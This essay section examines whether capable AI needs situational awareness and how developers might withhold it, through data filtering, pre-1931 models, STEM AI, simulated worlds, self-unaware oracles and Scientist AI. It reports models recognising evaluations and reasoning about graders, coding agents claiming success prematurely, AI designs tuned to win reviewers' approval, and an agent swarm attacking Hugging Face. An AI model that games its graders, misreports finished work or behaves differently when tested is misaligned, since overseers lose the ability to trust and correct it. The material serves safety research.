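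SAD scores correlate moderately with MMLU scores. If the two matched closely, a sceptic could call SAD another test of general knowledge, and if they were unrelated, situational awareness would not come with competence. Uuk and colleagues see even the moderate correlation as a reason to doubt that SAD isolates situational awareness. Situational awareness may also not be a single quantity. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness and found that only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. A model's skill at sorting transcripts did not predict its skill when a test separated format from purpose.

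Sahoo and colleagues argue that any general method for improving a model's reasoning about a subject such as chemistry also risks improving its reasoning about itself, because rules of inference work the same way on any subject. Their proof concerns what a model could infer from what it already knows about itself, and the model may never have occasion to draw those inferences. The closest experimental check compared open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning changed their ability to tell tests from real use by less than 0.015, and the difference was not significant in any pair.

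## Arguments that high competence does not need self-knowledge

AI systems may not need to know about their situation to be competent, though newer models tend to know more about it. Some systems that far outperform people have no model of themselves, and natural selection produced the human brain without a model of anything. Carlsmith expects capable systems to understand their situation by default, but he also gives some of the best reasons to doubt this.

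### Narrow systems that outperform people

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and beat the strongest existing programs at all three. It predicts which positions are likely to lead to a win, but it doesn't represent the computer it runs on or the people who could end the match. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of chemical building blocks, often about as accurately as laboratory measurements do. The translation programs of the 2010s turned English into Spanish without representing that a program was doing the translating.

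In each case, the problem contains everything the system needs to solve it. A protein folds the same way no matter which program predicts its shape. But the right way to move Marta's budget meeting depends on which calendars her assistant can open and how her colleagues react to its messages.

Even these systems are imperfect examples of competence without self-knowledge. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of its prediction, and biologists use the scores to decide which parts to trust. It can therefore assess its own reliability to some extent, though it has no information about what it is. In translation, general-purpose models have caught up with the specialists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in most language pairs in the 2024 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. Knowing that it was Claude presumably didn't help it translate. Translation doesn't seem to require self-knowledge,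 but some of the best translation systems now have it.

### Mathematics and AI research

Mathematics provides the best evidence that the pattern extends to harder and more open-ended work. In January 2026, an AI system called Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), it was the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI had solved by itself with no earlier solution in the literature. Aristotle wrote its proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every logical step. A system with such a checker can succeed even if it judges its own work poorly, because it can keep trying until a proof passes.

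In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and that another model then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof came with 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, but other mathematicians had not yet checked it when that article was published.

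Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, so people still have to check that a system has proved what they wanted it to prove. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match the paper published with it, though Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem.

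*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes proofs in ordinary language, as most mathematicians do. The proof checker Lean can't check such proofs. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, another looks for errors and a third revises the solution, until the checking part approves it or the agent runs out of attempts. Separating the checking from the writing helped the underlying model find flaws it had missed. This may be because training encourages models to bluff, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

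On a set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia returned answers to fewer than 60% of the problems and got more than 82% of those right. Feng and colleagues say that its habit of admitting failure made their work with it more efficient, since few experts have time to check proofs. Aletheia benefits from judging its own success, but it does this by checking the proof as it could check anyone's, which requires a lot of knowledge about proofs and none about Aletheia.

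This method still lets mistakes through. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia on ten research-level problems in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*. Both answered the same six and left the other four blank. One got four of its six answers right and the other got five, counting one that two of seven experts considered incomplete. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that only 6.5% of Aletheia's answers were useful in an earlier run on 700 open problems.

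AI systems have had more trouble with research that has no clear right answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two experiments in which agents debugged code, managed processors and ran large experiments without help, but didn't produce papers good enough for a top conference. Some failures were in research judgement, such as not finding a new idea after the evidence had ruled out the first. Others look more like failures to keep track of where they were in a long project. The agents didn't abandon approaches that weren't working, lacked awareness of their context and drifted from their instructions. Two experiments can't show that better self-knowledge would have fixed these problems.

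Failures like these may not last. *Vibe Reasoning* (2025) attributed models' failure to solve a hard problem from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad to their inability to evaluate their own outputs. Within about a month, a newer Gemini model solved the problem using a very large amount of computation, though it had been public for six months by then.

### Evolution, insects and robots

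Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and immune systems without representing anything. Random changes that help organisms reproduce become more common. But this process takes a huge number of failures, so it could not be used to run a hospital.

Natural selection also produced people, who do have models of themselves. Carlsmith quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggests that optimising anything hard enough may tend to produce planners, as selection for reproduction eventually produced humans. Similarly, the AI training process does not represent the model's situation, but the model it produces might.

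Insects are a better comparison for a finished system. Termites build ventilated mounds taller than a person, though no termite has a plan of the mound. Each one mostly responds to its immediate surroundings, including soil that other termites have put down. Desert ants, however, do keep track of their own movement. After searching for food, they walk straight home, measuring the distance by their steps. In *The Ant Odometer* (2006), Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf glued stilts to ants' legs before the journey home, and the ants walked about 50% too far. The ants' method relies on their legs staying the same length. This works well because their legs rarely change, but Marta's assistant can get a new tool or lose a permission overnight.

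The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligence needs no internal representation, and he built robots out of simple reactions that linked sensors directly to motors. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) describes Herbert, a robot that collected empty drinks cans from offices at MIT. Herbert's arm began to reach when its controller detected that the wheels had stopped turning, without any internal signal that the robot had arrived at a can. Brooks held that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot can look at its surroundings when it needs to instead of storing a description of them.

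Herbert still used a fact about itself, whether its wheels were moving, but it sensed that fact. Sensing works for robots that only have to react to the present, which fits Richens and colleagues' finding that agents pursuing only immediate outcomes need no world model. It doesn't work if the agent can no longer observe what matters, as in Nayebi's example of the withdrawn permission.

### People who misjudge themselves

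People often do difficult things well while being wrong about themselves. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students who were finishing their theses when they would be done. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Even their average forecast if everything went as badly as possible was only 49 days. Researchers have since found the same optimism about many other tasks.

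The students finished their theses anyway, so competence is possible with an inaccurate self-model, as it was for the coding agents that could barely tell their good fixes from their bad ones. But the students did have self-models, since they knew how much they had written, what they found hard and whose thesis it was. In another experiment, students who had to connect their forecast to how earlier assignments had gone no longer underestimated the time they needed. They seem to have had the relevant self-knowledge but not used it. People also have deadlines and supervisors, which limit the damage a bad forecast can do.

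Human overconfidence is therefore good evidence that competent systems can be wrong about themselves, but not that they can do without any self-model. It also gives little reason to expect that capable AI will lack strategic awareness. Carlsmith's test requires only that a system predict the effects of power about as well as people can, so a system could make mistakes as large as people's and still pass.

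### The poor record of arguments from human methods

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could only play chess.

Carlsmith thinks that claims of the form "humans do this task using that ability, so AI will need the ability too" have quite a poor record. Humans often plan with a broad picture of what is going on, but the pressures that shaped human evolution may be very different from those that shape AI. He writes that in 2021 it was unclear whether systems like GPT-3 or DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar planned at all, though one might have expected complex code or the strategy game StarCraft to require high-level planning. Self-driving cars mostly lacked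 a broad understanding of events, which one might have expected driving to require. Similarly, the fact that squirrels bury nuts does not show that they plan for the winter.

Since then, the coding example has become less clear. A program can suggest the next few lines of code without any plan, but developers now give coding agents whole projects and tell them their permissions, tools and remaining budgets. The prediction that coding requires planning was probably wrong for small pieces of code but may turn out to be right for large projects.

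Carlsmith's warning counts most against predictions based on how people work. His own robot butler example is partly such a prediction, since it starts from what a human butler knows. Other claims about self-knowledge depend only on the task. If an assistant can no longer edit a calendar, any plan that relies on editing it will fail, whatever kind of system made the plan. Nayebi's proof that competent agents must remember such differences does not mention people. So the warning gives more reason to doubt that AI needs a rich, humanlike sense of self than to doubt that it needs to know what it can currently do.

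### Systems made of parts

Large organisations do complicated work without any one employee understanding all of it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could work similarly. He described a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources, instead of one general agent. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and a third test the designs. The circuit designer would not need information about who runs it. Some services would develop new services, so AI could improve quickly without any system improving itself.

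Carlsmith applies this idea to the job of chief executive, which seems to need a view of the whole company. In his example, one system predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the first rates highly. A third predicts whether human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks for further systems. None of these systems is trying to raise the company's earnings.

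The combined system is trying to raise the company's earnings, because its designers built it for that purpose. Carlsmith says that it would show agentic planning and strategic awareness even though no single part did. If buying up a rival's suppliers would raise earnings, the part that generates plans might well suggest it. But the combined system understands the company's power, and none of its parts would necessarily know that it was an AI or who had built it. A modular system could therefore have strategic awareness with very little situational awareness.

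People could do some of the work in between. For example, a real panel of judges could replace the system that predicts their verdicts. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a working system that keeps a person involved. Ordinary agents tend to claim success too early, so strict rules stop a coding agent from marking its work as finished until the code passes its tests and a reviewing agent accepts it. In one example, the agent's search for a solution was too slow and the reviewer kept rejecting the code, so the coordinating agent had to tell the mathematician about the problem and ask for a better idea. The rules and the mathematician made up for the coding agent's poor judgement of its own work.

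Carlsmith expects pressure to remove people from such systems, because humans would increasingly slow the AI down. Drexler doesn't think oversight has to slow things down so much. Carlsmith also cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that customers want results more than advice, just as they would rather be driven somewhere than get good directions. People who stay involved are a check only if their decisions change what the system does.

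Some developers have also moved away from fixed divisions of labour. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* contrasts the strict hierarchy of agents that OpenAI presented in 2025 with its newer agents, which organise their own teams. OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and gives them tools for messaging each other. When hundreds of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they divided up the work without prompting. Unlike Drexler's services, these agents are general models that apply broad knowledge to whatever part of the work they take on. To divide the work, they also have to keep track of which part is theirs.

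### How far the arguments reach

The table shows how well each argument applies to four kinds of work.

| Argument | Closed problems | Advice | Long projects among people | Strategy against opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems outperform people | Well | Partly | Hardly | Partly |
| Evolution, insects and simple robots do without self-models | Partly | Hardly | Hardly | Partly |
| People succeed despite misjudging themselves | Well | Partly | Partly | Hardly |
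| Predictions from human methods often fail | Well | Well | Partly | Partly |
| Systems can divide the work into parts | Well | Well | Partly | Hardly |

A closed problem, such as proving a theorem or predicting a protein's shape, has an answer that doesn't depend on who finds it. All the arguments apply to closed problems to some extent, especially if software can check the answer. Trial and error also works if failed attempts use few resources.

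An adviser can rely on the person who asked to understand and handle much of the situation. Marta can describe the meeting to a system that has no access to her calendar, then act on its suggestion herself. The system doesn't need to know its name or developer, but it does need to know something about Marta. It is also much more useful if it can tell her when its advice is probably wrong, as Aletheia's collaborators found.

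Long projects among people are harder because the agent's own actions keep changing the situation. It has to remember what it promised, what it has already tried and what people will allow it to do. People or software can supply some of this information, so dividing the work still helps. But the AI research experiments suggest that today's agents have trouble without it.

Competing against opponents doesn't always require self-knowledge. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without any model of doctors, and AlphaZero needs no model of itself because both players see the whole board. Poker is different because a player's bets give away information about their cards. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that beat leading professionals. Before betting, Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that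 its bets don't reveal its actual hand. It has to consider how it looks to its opponents, but it doesn't represent the fact that it is a program. In business, war or network security, opponents can also attack the system itself, so a planner has to represent its own computers and the people who run it.

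## Withholding the knowledge from training data

Some valuable work seems to need little self-knowledge, so developers could try to build systems for it that never acquire any. They could start with the training text, where models learn most of what they know about AI. A developer might leave out only text about AI safety and testing. More drastic proposals include leaving out all text about AI, training only on science and mathematics, avoiding anything that teaches a system about people, or training it in a simulated world without computers.

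### How data filtering works

Data filtering removes chosen material from training text so that a model does not learn it. Rathi and Radford write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that most leading developers already do basic filtering for safety.

A developer that wants to remove text about safety tests first has to decide what counts. A paper describing a benchmark clearly counts, but a novel in which a robot takes an exam is harder to classify. The developer then has to find this text among hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read.

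O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. A language model listed key terms from about 24,000 relevant documents. A simple program kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. The rest could go to a classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to estimate the probability that a document is unwanted. The filter then removed documents whose probability exceeded a chosen threshold. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the main model.

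For most of the text, O'Brien and colleagues removed everything the list caught without using the classifier, which was 8.42% of documents. For the last stage of pretraining, they found that removing everything the list caught would remove 9.36% of documents, while letting the classifier decide which of those to remove would remove 4.96%. Nearly half of the documents the list caught were therefore probably harmless.

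Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for another. Suppose a collection of a million documents includes 10,000 about how people test AI systems. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about testing that the filter removes | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Documents about testing that it misses | 500 | 100 |
| Other documents that it removes by mistake | 19,800 | 99,000 |
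| Share of the whole collection lost | 2.9% | 10.9% |

Even with the lower threshold, a collection of 500 million documents would still contain 50,000 about testing, and a model can learn from small remnants. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents, because a few of these quoted French phrases. A model could learn about chatbots in the same way, from a passing remark in a cookery blog.

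To catch such remarks without discarding the whole blog, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. Their software either hid the flagged tokens from the model or let the model read them without learning to predict them. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained without the medical tokens was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was a 30th. The token-filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering worked better as models got larger, though even their largest was tiny by current standards.

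A developer has to filter the data before training starts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, explains that methods applied after training may suppress an unwanted behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it. A developer that later notices a kind of document the filter missed has to train the model again. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to running one chip for more than two years, and the leading models are far larger.

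### What happened when researchers filtered out dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in their training text. On questions where a model had to rate each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous biology. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge outside biology, reading comprehension and common sense.

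The ignorance was also hard to undo with further training. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models made safe by post-training methods.

But the filtered models could easily get the knowledge from the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read and use them. A version of Marta's assistant that had never read about safety tests could likewise learn about them from one web page.

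They also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones by adding documents of invented biology. This worked no better than filtering, and it often increased the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with biological ideas in general. A developer that tried to teach a model false things about how people test AI might have the same problem.

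These models were weak for their size and had no training in conversation, so the results may not carry over to today's assistants. O'Brien and colleagues also think that filtering works better on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents than on general tendencies such as toxic language, where it has worked poorly. If so, filtering could keep a model from learning which phrases a particular safety test uses, but it would do less about the model's tendency to consider what its grader wants, which is more like a general habit than a fact.

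### Leaving out text about AI

In the mildest proposal, Tice and colleagues suggest that developers might selectively remove text such as detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's written reasoning, because it could help the model infer when someone is watching. This would mainly disadvantage safety researchers, who would have a model that knows little about their subject.

Removing that text would not fully prevent evaluation awareness. Models also detect signs of evaluation in the test itself, such as unusually formal requests. OpenAI found that its o3 model reasoned more about graders as reinforcement learning went on, and filtering pretraining text does not stop that.

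The next step is to remove nearly all discussion of AI, which Tice and colleagues tried alongside their experiment with invented stories. They removed the text their blocklist had flagged but kept basic knowledge about AI, and filled the gap with repeats of other documents. The table compares how often this filtered model and two of their other models chose the harmful action.

| What the model had read | Harmful choices, first set of questions | Harmful choices, second set |
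|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing this knowledge from the training data improved the models' behaviour, but adding stories of AIs behaving well improved it much more. The researchers suggest this is because their stories often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered model had seen little or nothing about how an AI behaves when the stakes are high. A developer that mainly wants good behaviour may therefore do better to add text than to remove it.

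The experiment measured behaviour, not self-knowledge, so it doesn't show whether the filtered model was less able to work out that it was an AI or to recognise a test. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could check. They might find little difference, because even Gemma 2 9B, which is larger, was only slightly better than guessing at telling tests from real use. A convincing comparison would probably need much larger models trained with and without the text, and nobody seems to have published one.

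### Models that have read only old text

A developer can also exclude all text about modern AI by training only on text from before an early cutoff date. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. It can converse and answer questions much as a well-read person of the time might, but its training text contains nothing about digital computers.

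The researchers tested whether the model could learn to program by showing it a few short Python programs in the prompt. It wrote some very simple programs correctly, mostly single lines or small changes to the examples, and did far worse than models trained on modern web text. Like the filtered biology models, it could use information in the prompt that was missing from its training data. But the result is weak evidence of how much text about AI contributes, since the training data also lacked almost a century of other text.

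Filtering by date is also hard. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, after the cutoff. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and an old book may have a modern introduction.

### Training only on science and mathematics

A stricter proposal, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger calls STEM AI, is to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would also inspect the model's internals to check that it was not thinking about anything else. Such a model would know little about people, so it should be much worse at deceiving them.

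Better predictions of protein structures or new materials could be worth more than a great deal of office work, and AlphaFold shows that a specialised system can predict protein structures very well. But the strongest mathematical results of 2026 came from general models pretrained on ordinary text, so they don't show what a model trained only on mathematics could do. Ordinary text may help with mathematics, for instance by teaching a model how people explain an argument or recover from a mistake.

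The boundary is also hard to maintain. Scientific papers describe computer simulations, neural networks and the scientists' own mistakes. A model that thinks only about technical problems might still solve one by designing another system, and that system might not stay within the same limits.

The model Hubinger proposes, which knows nothing about people, would also be of little use to researchers who want advanced AI to help make later systems safe, because that work is largely about what people want and how they might be misled. STEM AI could therefore speed up AI development without speeding up safety research.

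### Avoiding models of people

Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a broader case against teaching AI about people in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They define a human model as anything that captures how people think, behave or judge, such as a system that predicts whether people will approve of an outcome. They suggest that researchers put more effort into developing advanced AI that works without such models.

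Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI's work is easier to check if the AI doesn't know what its checkers tend to approve. Suppose an AI designs a public transport system for a new city, and experts review the design. If the AI knows only about transport, a design that looks good to the experts probably is good. If it also knows what experts tend to approve, some of its designs may look good for that reason alone. They compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject.

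For example, suppose half of the AI's designs are good and the experts approve all of these. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, an approved design has a 91% chance of being good. If the AI has learned what impresses the experts and they now approve 60% of the bad designs, despite being just as careful as before, the chance falls to about 63%.

Avoiding human models does not remove the problem entirely. If the experts reject a bad design, the developers will adjust the AI and try again, and they can eventually end up with a system whose mistakes the experts miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker than when the AI itself is optimizing for approval.

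They also worry about mistakes in building the system. If an AI that knows a lot about people goes wrong, it can use that knowledge to find security weaknesses or manipulate its overseers. An error in an AI that only solves puzzles would probably be less dangerous.

Kumar and Garrabrant then explain why their advice is hard to follow. Somebody has to turn what people want into a precise task, and an AI without a model of people can't help with that. When Marta asks her assistant to "sort out Thursday", the missing details are all about her and her colleagues. Even tasks that seem independent of people contain information about them. A transport system is designed for human passengers, and a set of puzzles reveals something about whoever wrote it. A system that learns from people's corrections also learns about those people, but a developer that avoided human feedback would give up one of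 the main ways to correct an AI's behaviour.

They conclude that developers should decide early whether to use human models, and then either build very good ones or avoid them completely. They expect an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

### Raising agents in a simulated world

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Jacob Cannell proposes a world of this kind, although he wants his agents to understand each other. They would grow up in a simulated society with primitive technology, perhaps with magic in place of machines, and would have to cooperate and compete to survive. Human judges would watch and score how well each agent treated the others. Cannell thinks the agents would be even less able than we are to discover that their world was artificial,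 because they would have no words for computation or simulation. Without that knowledge, they could not behave well just to pass the test.

Cannell recognises that agents could suspect a test without knowing anything about computers. Many human religions teach that someone judges our lives and rewards or punishes us afterwards, and an agent that believed this would have a reason to behave well whatever its real aims. He therefore wants designers to create worlds whose religions do not include such divine judgement. His worry suggests that an agent could have some form of evaluation awareness without having read about AI.

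The ignorance in this plan is temporary. The simulation tests a design, meaning the agent's structure and the way it learns. Developers would then train the best design again in the real world, with access to human knowledge. Cannell expects this to be cheap because developers already train many experimental systems on the way to a finished one. If they would have needed N training runs anyway, they would now need N + 1. He also thinks running the simulated world would cost little compared with running the agents.

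If 20 runs all cost the same, one more adds 5%. But the last run is usually the largest. If 19 small runs cost one unit each and the final one costs 20, repeating the final run outside the simulation raises the total from 39 units to 59, or about 51%. The estimate also leaves out the fact that language models learn from text people have already written, while Cannell's agents would have to get their experience inside the simulation, perhaps over a very long time. Nobody has yet trained a generally capable system this way, so the estimate is untested.

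Good behaviour in the simulation might also not last. The final system would learn that it is an AI, that people train and test it, and what it could do with more computing power. The simulated agents would have known none of this, so their behaviour would not show how they would respond to learning it. Cannell himself thinks that what a mind can do depends greatly on what it knows. He writes that a genius such as Einstein, raised in a village in 400 BCE, might at best have become another Plato and would more likely have been a farmer.

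### Whether a capable system would infer what is missing

The main objection to all these proposals is that a capable system could work out what its developers removed. Cotra expects this of her imaginary Alex, and Carlsmith thinks it increasingly likely as systems become more sophisticated. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues tested a small version of this ability. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that gave distances from well-known cities to a city identified only by a number. Afterwards the models could say that the unknown city was Paris and answer further questions about it, such as which country it was in.

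No single document contained the answer, so a filter that looked for documents naming Paris would have removed nothing. GPT-4 was better at such inferences than GPT-3.5, which supports Cotra and Carlsmith's view that they get harder to prevent as models improve. But the inferences were unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated patterns.

The models in this experiment already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to match the clues to it. A model that had never read about AI would have to form the idea of a language model for itself before it could conclude that it was one. That is a much harder inference, and the experiment gives little evidence about whether a model could make it.

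A model might work out an idea that was withheld from its training data. Unless its developers had also removed everything about computers and people, it would know that people write programs and test new products before relying on them. If it read in its system prompt that it was a program that answers questions, it could guess that some of those questions were tests. But general knowledge would not be enough for Marta's assistant to guess arbitrary details, such as its own name, the phrases in a safety test or how often the administrator reads its log.

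Filtering training data is most likely to succeed with arbitrary details that appear in few documents and that the model will not encounter in its work. It is least likely to hide the general fact that people build, test and correct AI systems, particularly from a capable system that is told every day that it is an AI.

### What the missing text is worth

Each proposal gives up different kinds of work, and leaves different ways for the knowledge to return.

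| What developers leave out | Work that suffers most | How the knowledge could still arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Text about AI safety and testing | Safety research | Signs of a test in the input, or rewards in later training |
| All text about AI | AI research, software that uses AI, advice about AI products | System prompt, web search, project files |
| Everything except science and mathematics | Writing, teaching, law and office work | Papers about computing, or systems that the model designs |
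| Anything that teaches a system about people | Personal assistance, management and sales | People's corrections, or tasks designed for human use |
| The real world | All real work, until developers retrain the design outside | The final training run |

Withholding knowledge about language models is probably becoming a bigger handicap for coding agents. When few programs used these models, an agent could do without knowing about them. Now Tomás might want the booking software to use a language model to read emails, and an agent that had read nothing about such models would not know how to connect one or what mistakes to expect from it.

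Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered the average score of Tice and colleagues' models on seven general tests only from 0.49 to 0.48. Those tests covered subjects such as school mathematics, factual recall and following instructions, but not programming, AI research or work as a personal assistant, which are the uses that would suffer most. Cotra's claim that censorship would dramatically reduce a system's value therefore hasn't been directly tested.

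A developer could recover some of the lost value by supplying the missing text when a job needs it, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use facts given in the prompt. Tomás could give the coding agent the documentation for a language model, which might let it write the email reader well but would also give it a description of systems like itself.

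## Withholding the knowledge by design or during use

A developer could also let a system read everything about AI but try to stop it from connecting what it reads to itself. The system would learn how people train and test language models but not that it is one, and it would keep the general information that models trained on filtered data lose. The developer could build this separation into the design, or take an ordinary model and withhold information about its situation during use.

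### A world model without a "me"

In a 2019 LessWrong post, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, with no knowledge of itself. It would learn by predicting missing pieces of internet data and build a detailed world model in which nothing is marked as "me". If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might know from the news that an AI project was using that supercomputer, but it would not conclude that it was that project.

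Since the oracle would not know that anyone was asking it questions, ordinary software would have to search its world model for answers. To find a cure for cancer, the software would request the most probable scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. The result might describe a scientist who combines two therapies, and people could then try the combination. Once newspapers had reported this success, the oracle would know about it. A search for an Alzheimer's cure might then return a story in which scientists in Mexico get the answer from an AI oracle. To avoid this, Byrnes would request a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to such oracles.

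Byrnes thought that a system with no idea that it existed could not set out to manipulate people or preserve itself. He thought it could compete with any other type of AI, even without reinforcement learning and with people having to act on its answers. Training on prediction had already made GPT-2 quite capable, and there was far more data to learn from, including about 100,000 years of YouTube video. The system could help people improve it if they described its design and asked how scientists might make such a system better.

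Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably avoid the dangers of agents, but objected that nobody knew how to build one. He expected a descendant of GPT-2 to develop a self-model, because knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it. He also saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would develop one.

For example, suppose Marta asks for the chance that enough people will attend Friday's meeting to hold a vote, and forwards the answer to everyone. If the forecast is 90%, people decide the trip is worthwhile and come, but if it is 20%, they stay home. Either forecast could therefore turn out to be right. A system that doesn't know anyone reads its forecasts might forecast 60%, which would have been correct if Marta had kept it to herself.

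Byrnes accepted some of the criticism. He withdrew his claim that any system that turns an input into an output by a fixed computation is self-unaware, because it conflicted with his own definition. He also corrected his example of an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, which would search for the program that best predicts its data and might find one that has a self-model.

Byrnes still hoped that engineers could label some of a system's variables as information about the world and others as information about the system, then verify that the two never mix. Unlike filtering, this would restrict what the system can record about its own operation and leave its data alone. One commenter explained why cleaning the data would be hard. He had worked for a company that removed personal details from customer data to the legal standard, and it later found that it could still narrow any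 record down to about three people. Byrnes agreed, but his own approach has a problem too, because today's neural networks don't come with labelled variables, so there is nothing obvious to keep apart.

Later evidence partly supports each side. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models reacted differently to their own writing only after post-training, so prediction alone may produce less of a self-model than Shah expected. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Olmo 3, a family of open models, distinguished tests from real use internally even before post-training. A model can make that distinction without a concept of itself, though it would need only one more fact to apply the distinction to itself.

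The proposal works only for systems that don't act. In a footnote, Byrnes wrote that a self-unaware agent would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour to that model, with hard-to-predict results. Another commenter expected someone to build an agent around the oracle's world model very soon, because agents are useful. Byrnes replied that people would always be tempted to explore riskier designs, and that an oracle able to invent technology would help them prepare. His later work has mostly concerned "brain-like" AI that learns partly from reward and plans with its world model, which is the kind of system he had hoped to avoid.

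### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed proposal for an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, which they call Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability, with an inference machine, which takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true. The system would treat a sentence in an email as evidence that someone wrote it, and the sentence being true as only one possible explanation of why they wrote it.

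The plan for Scientist AI specifies "no built-in situational awareness". Bengio and colleagues think an agent becomes situationally aware when it can observe its surroundings, keep track of its goals over time and reason about both. Scientist AI would therefore answer each question with no memory of earlier ones. Questions would also leave out any reference to the AI. If a question has to mention the AI, it would be about what would happen if the AI's answer had no effect, for instance because someone deleted it immediately.

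In Marta's case, Scientist AI would give the 60% forecast, the chance of a vote if nobody sees a forecast. It couldn't influence the meeting by choosing between two forecasts that would each come true. But Marta would have to work out what will happen once she forwards the answer. Withholding knowledge of its influence from the AI makes it safer but makes its prediction less useful, as Shah's objection implies.

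There is also a mathematical limit to what a question can ask the system to imagine. The probability of an answer Y, given a premise X, is

P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

If the premise is impossible given everything the system knows, both numbers on the right are zero and any answer fits, so a hidden goal could influence which answer the system gives. The premise "Suppose that nobody reads this answer" is harmless, but "Suppose that nobody has ever built an AI" contradicts a great deal of recent text. Bengio and colleagues would reject questions with extremely improbable premises and have a second copy of the system judge whether releasing an answer could cause harm.

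Scientist AI would still need some knowledge about itself, especially how far to trust its own estimates. For example, it might check an agent's proposed actions and block any with more than a 5% chance of causing harm. If it estimates a 2% chance for an action but the margin of error extends up to 8%, it should block the action. It can do this without knowing its name or who built it. The copy that decides whether to release an answer has to predict what people would do with that answer, so it needs a model of systems like itself, though only as part of its model of the world.

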